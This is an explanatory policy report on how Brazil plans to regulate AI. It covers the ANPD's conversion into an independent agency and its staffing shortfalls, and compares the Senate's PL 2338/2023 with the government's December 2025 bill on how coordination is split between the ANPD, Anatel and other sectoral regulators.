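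The ANPD imposed six sanctions in about five years, a thin record for a body that wanted to police AI across the economy. It says this is deliberate, because it first tries to get organisations to correct their conduct and punishes those that do not. That method is respectable, but a shortage of inspectors would also produce few sanctions. Over the same period the agency received 1,471 reports of security incidents. It acknowledged the strain in its 2024 amendments, which would have let the coordinator deal with complaints in batches because it could not be expected to have a structure on the scale of the courts.

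### From authority to agency

Before anyone pressed the point, Wimmer had conceded to the senators that any wider mandate depended on giving the ANPD the technical independence and administrative autonomy that the regulatory agencies and Cade already had. The May 2024 amendments wrote this into the definition of the coordinating authority, which would take no orders from a ministry and would have directors with fixed terms. The ANPD's practical reason was that the coordinator would also regulate the state. If a ministry used AI to cut off someone's benefits, a regulator under the government's control would be badly placed to investigate.

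On 17 September 2025, Presidência da República's *Medida Provisória nº 1.317, de 17 de setembro de 2025* (2025) turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency and created a career for its specialists. The measure would lapse unless Congress approved it in time. The minutes of the Congresso Nacional (2025) show that a joint committee approved Senator Alessandro Vieira's version on 17 December and rejected all 40 proposed amendments as unconstitutional. The Chamber passed it on 9 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Provisional Measure No. 1317 entered into force*, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed the final law on 25 February.

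That law, Congresso Nacional's *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026), gives the ANPD functional, technical, decision-making, administrative and financial autonomy, the same five kinds the agency had listed in 2024. The ANPD keeps a formal link to the Ministry of Justice but now comes under the same statute as Anatel. Its current directors will finish their terms, and their successors will follow the rules for agency boards. The ANPD is now about as independent as Anatel in law, but its financial autonomy is weaker in practice while the government can propose a budget so far below what the agency says it needs.

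The law also converts 797 vacant administrative posts elsewhere in the government, at no extra cost, into 200 posts for data protection specialists and 18 senior posts. It creates another 26 senior posts. The specialists can seize goods, close premises and call on the police if someone obstructs them. They are on the same pay scale as Anatel's specialists, which has run from about 17,700 to 29,100 reais a month since April 2026, so the ANPD can compete with Anatel for recruits.

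All 200 specialist posts were still empty on 1 December 2026, more than nine months after the law created them, because candidates must first pass a public examination. The government had authorised the examination by June (Malagolini, 2026, *Concurso ANPD 2026 autorizado*), and the agency had chosen Cebraspe to organise it by mid-November (DOL, 2026, *Cebraspe será a banca do concurso ANPD; saiba mais!*). The examination will fill 50 posts immediately, but candidates will not sit it until 2027 (Gullino, 2026, *ANPD confirma banca do seu primeiro concurso, com 50 vagas imediatas*).

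In the meantime the ANPD has relied on temporary staff. In 2025 it held a selection to hire up to 213 of them. It began calling up candidates that December, with ANPD's *Edital de Convocação nº 1, de 12 de dezembro de 2025* (2025), and was still calling them up in March 2026. If every temporary and specialist post were filled and nobody left, the agency would have about 570 staff, roughly 40% as many as Anatel had in 2023. Some of them would have to work on the children's online safety law, which took effect in March 2026.

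Experienced managers are also hard to attract. On 1 December 2026 the ANPD opened the top post in its security incidents unit, previously reserved for career civil servants, to people from the private sector. The post pays 14,420 reais a month, about half what private companies typically pay an information security manager, according to *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados* (Queiroz, 2026).

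## What the bill and the government decided

The bill the Senate passed in December 2024 gave the coordinating role to the ANPD. A year later President Lula's government sent Congress its own bill, which kept the ANPD as AI regulator but put a council made up mostly of ministers above it. Neither text is law yet. Successive drafts also gave more power to the sectoral regulators, so the coordinating role that Anatel failed to get was smaller than the one first proposed.

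### From an unnamed authority to the ANPD

Article 32 of Pacheco's May 2023 Senate bill left the executive to designate the regulator, which avoided the constitutional problem that had led Temer to veto the LGPD's regulator. That body would have held all the main powers, from writing the rules to imposing the penalties. It would have had to consult the sectoral regulators before changing the high-risk list and keep a permanent forum with them.

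In *Parecer*, the rapporteur's report to the CTIA, Gomes (2024) described two of the other models senators could consider. PL 21/2020, a bill from the Chamber, left AI regulation to sectoral bodies with technical expertise. An amendment by Marcos Pontes let the government choose the authority and added a national council to guide and supervise the use of AI.

Gomes's own text of 24 April 2024 combined these ideas by placing sectoral regulators under a coordinator that the executive would choose. In May, Congress was still waiting for that choice. The ANPD was added to the bill between then and 10 December, when the Senate passed a text that made it the competent authority. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that day that the ANPD would supervise a system of state bodies, self-regulatory organisations and experts.

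The clause gives no reason for preferring the ANPD to Anatel. The most likely reason is the overlap with the LGPD, since any other coordinator would have had to share authority with the ANPD over most automated decisions about people. Senators could have chosen the ANPD on that basis even if they thought Anatel fully capable.

### Who does what in the SIA

Data Privacy Brasil commissioned a legal opinion on the Senate's text from Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma, a law professor. The organisation took the ANPD's role as given in its questions to her, so *Opinião Legal* (Palma, 2025) examines how the system would work and does not compare the ANPD with Anatel.

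Article 4 defines the coordinating and sectoral authorities. Article 45 brings them together with a committee of experts and scientists and a council called the Cria, which the ANPD would run to keep the regulators' work consistent.

| Task | ANPD as coordinator | Sectoral authority |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Issues general rules on AI (art. 46) | Issues specific rules that respect the general ones (art. 48) |
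| High-risk uses | Gives general guidance and publishes the combined list (art. 16) | Specifies which uses in its field are high-risk (art. 16) |
| Impact assessments | Sets general criteria (art. 25) | Receives and reviews them (art. 16) |
| Serious incidents | No direct role | Receives reports and can order corrective steps (art. 42) |
| Penalties | Sets the procedure and criteria, and can take preventive measures (art. 50) | Punishes breaches in its field (art. 48) |

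In activities without a regulator, article 47 gives the ANPD full power to make rules, inspect and punish.

The ANPD did not get the exclusive power to punish that it had requested in May 2024. Under Article 16, the sectoral authorities also kept the power to list uses that are not high-risk, and their view prevails on technical questions in their markets.

### A phone company, a bank and a shop

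Suppose a phone company replaces its call centre with an AI assistant. Anatel would write any special rules for such assistants and could fine the company for breaking them. The assistant would probably not be high-risk if it only explained bills, but it might be if it decided who could keep a connection, because Pacheco's original list included decisions about access to essential services. The ANPD would set the deadlines and procedures for customers seeking an explanation, and would act under the LGPD if the assistant leaked their data.

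If Anatel were the coordinator, it would write both the general and the specific rules, and the phone company would answer to a single body under the AI law. That would be simpler for the company, but it would remove the outside check on how Anatel treats an industry it has supervised since 1997.

The Central Bank would have the same role for a bank that scores borrowers with AI as Anatel has for the phone company. It would decide which kinds of scoring were high-risk, within the bill's categories, and read the bank's impact assessments. The ANPD would write the general rules and continue to enforce the LGPD's right to have an automated decision reviewed. If Anatel were the coordinator, the Central Bank's job would stay the same, but the bank would have to follow rules from three regulators instead of two. Anatel would write the general rules on explaining a refused loan, while the ANPD would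 still interpret the right to have that refusal reviewed.

The choice matters most for the online clothing shop that screens warehouse applicants with AI. As the residual regulator in this case, the ANPD would write the detailed rules, read the shop's impact assessment, investigate complaints and impose any fine. If Anatel were in charge, it would take over these tasks with no experience regulating hiring, and the ANPD would still police the use of applicants' personal data.

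The shop's case could change if the government treated the Ministry of Labour as the sectoral authority for employment, because the residual regulator would then no longer oversee hiring tools across the economy. The Senate's definition covers bodies that regulate "specific sectors", and employment is part of every sector, so it is unclear whether the ministry qualifies.

### When regulators disagree

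The Senate's text gives the ANPD no general power to overrule a sectoral authority. Palma supports this, arguing that the coordinator should not rank above the other regulators, because it lacks their knowledge of their markets. But the text also creates overlaps that somebody has to resolve.

In Article 25, for example, one paragraph has the ANPD set how often companies must update the impact assessments of high-risk systems, and the next gives a similar task to the sectoral authority. If the ANPD required an update every year and Anatel every two years, a phone company could cite a legal basis for following either. Specific rules must respect general ones, which favours the ANPD, but sectoral authorities such as Anatel prevail on technical matters.

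Under the bill, the regulators can either discuss such a clash in the Cria, or the ANPD and the sectoral authority can sign a regulatory agreement on how to divide the work. Agreements should prevent many disputes, but both sides must consent, so they are less useful once a dispute has begun. Palma recommends a shared agenda for new rules, joint decisions and a range of ways to settle disputes, from an informal conversation to a ruling by qualified third parties.

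Palma also warns that the bill never defines "general rules", so the ANPD could read the term broadly and regulate matters that belong to Anatel or the Central Bank. She would limit the ANPD's general rules to cases specified by law, the exercise of the rights in the bill, safeguards against systemic risks and emergencies, and the coordination of the SIA. The ANPD and the sectoral authorities also share some powers. Both could run regulatory sandboxes under their own rules, for example, and a company could pick the more lenient one.

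Palma cites Anatel in the opinion as an example of a regulator with "full institutional capacity" to regulate AI, in contrast to bodies still building theirs. Anatel did not commission the opinion, which makes it useful support for Baigorri's claim that the agency was ready. But Palma is describing a sectoral authority. She thinks a single "super agency" for AI would be unworkable, because no one body could have the expertise or budget for such varied uses, and that it would be at considerable risk of capture. The coordinator she describes is a generalist that rarely deals with specific questions.

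### The government's bill of December 2025

The government sent its bill on the SIA to Congress on 8 December 2025. The bill is a companion to PL 2338/2023 and changes that bill's design for the regulators. The government bill's text appears in *Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025), a request for legal analysis within the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros, a lawyers' institute.

A new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA), made up of the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD, would head the system. The council would set national AI policy and approve strategic guidelines for regulation, which the ANPD and the sectoral authorities would implement. It would also issue guidelines on how the sectoral authorities coordinate their powers, and could require a regulator to open a review of the high-risk list. The acronym Cria is still used, but now refers to an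 advisory committee of businesses and civil society.

The ANPD would still write binding general rules, including those on transparency, impact assessments and the reporting of serious incidents. It would also remain the regulator for "economic and social activities" that no sectoral authority covers, while the Senate's text refers only to economic activities. The sectoral authorities would still regulate, inspect and punish in their own fields. They would also decide how often companies in those fields update their impact assessments, which removes the overlap in article 25.

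The main change from the Senate's text is that ministers would share in the coordination. This resembles Pontes's council more than the independent coordinator the ANPD had asked for in 2024. Ministers in Brazil normally set policy for agencies, so the council is not improper in itself. But guidelines for regulation can come close to instructions, especially when the state itself uses AI. If a ministry used a high-risk system to cut off benefits, the ANPD could ask how the ministry had trained it and publish recommendations. The ANPD's president would also sit on the council, possibly with the head of that ministry.

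The bill would let the government decide by decree which sectoral authorities are part of the SIA. Anatel is an obvious candidate, but its formal place would depend on that decree.

### The constitutional objection

The Supreme Court also applies the rule behind Temer's veto to laws that give existing federal bodies new duties, so the president must introduce those bills too. A senator introduced PL 2338/2023, and the Senate's version gives the ANPD substantial new duties. A company fined under the resulting law could argue that the ANPD had no valid power to act. The court has held that the president's signature does not validate a bill that only the president could introduce.

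This objection does not apply to the clauses in the government's bill, because the president proposed them, but it still applies to the corresponding clauses in PL 2338/2023. The safest course would be to remove those clauses and establish the regulators through the government's bill. Congress would then have to pass the two bills together, or companies could face duties under the AI law that no agency had clear authority to enforce.

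Under the same rule, the Senate could not safely have given Anatel the coordinating role on its own initiative either, so Baigorri needed the government's support as well as votes in Congress. Deputies can still amend the president's bill if they keep to its subject and do not increase spending. They could therefore try to replace the ANPD with Anatel, but that would go against the government's declared choice.

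### The bill in the Chamber

A special committee of the Chamber took up the Senate's text in May 2025. The committee's *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) lists Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The first subject on its programme was how to define AI and which model of regulation to use. The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

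The vote was then delayed repeatedly. In late May 2026, Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) expected the bill to return to the agenda together with the government's bill. But on 9 June Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, postponed the vote. He said that deputies were still drafting the text and that it could advance only after talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The Senate's agreement matters because the bill began there, so any changes the Chamber makes go back to the senators, who can accept or reject them.

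Ribeiro had not finished his report at that point, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, so deputies had no completed text that could move the coordinating role to another agency. By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, during the election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

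On 2 December 2026 Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess due to begin on 23 December. Grandi (2026) reported in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* that the 2027 budget was a main priority. The Chamber also fast-tracked 16 bills on 2 December, including one on police access to platform users' data. No vote on PL 2338/2023 had been reported by 4 December.

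If the Chamber does not vote before the recess, the decision will probably fall to the deputies who take office on 1 February 2027. The Chamber's rules shelve many unfinished bills when a legislature ends but exempt those that come from the Senate or the president, so both AI bills would survive. The special committee would end with the legislature, so the new Chamber would have to set up another one or bring the bills to a vote some other way.

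### What Anatel keeps

Anatel can regulate operators' use of AI without waiting for Congress, because the General Telecommunications Law already gives it authority over their networks and services. Its July 2026 call for evidence on AI in telecoms fits this narrower role.

The answers would also help Anatel prepare for its duties under the Senate's text. As a sectoral authority, it would have to specify which telecom uses are high-risk and decide when companies can follow lighter rules. It could also approve industry codes of conduct and run its own sandbox. The government's bill would also let Anatel require a company to have a qualified technical officer for a high-risk system before putting it into use.

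Incident reports may be the most urgent of these tasks. If an AI system that manages traffic shut down a mobile network, the operator would have to notify Anatel under article 42, and Anatel could order it to limit the damage. But the AI law would not require such reports until Anatel, as the sectoral authority, had set a deadline and defined which incidents are serious.
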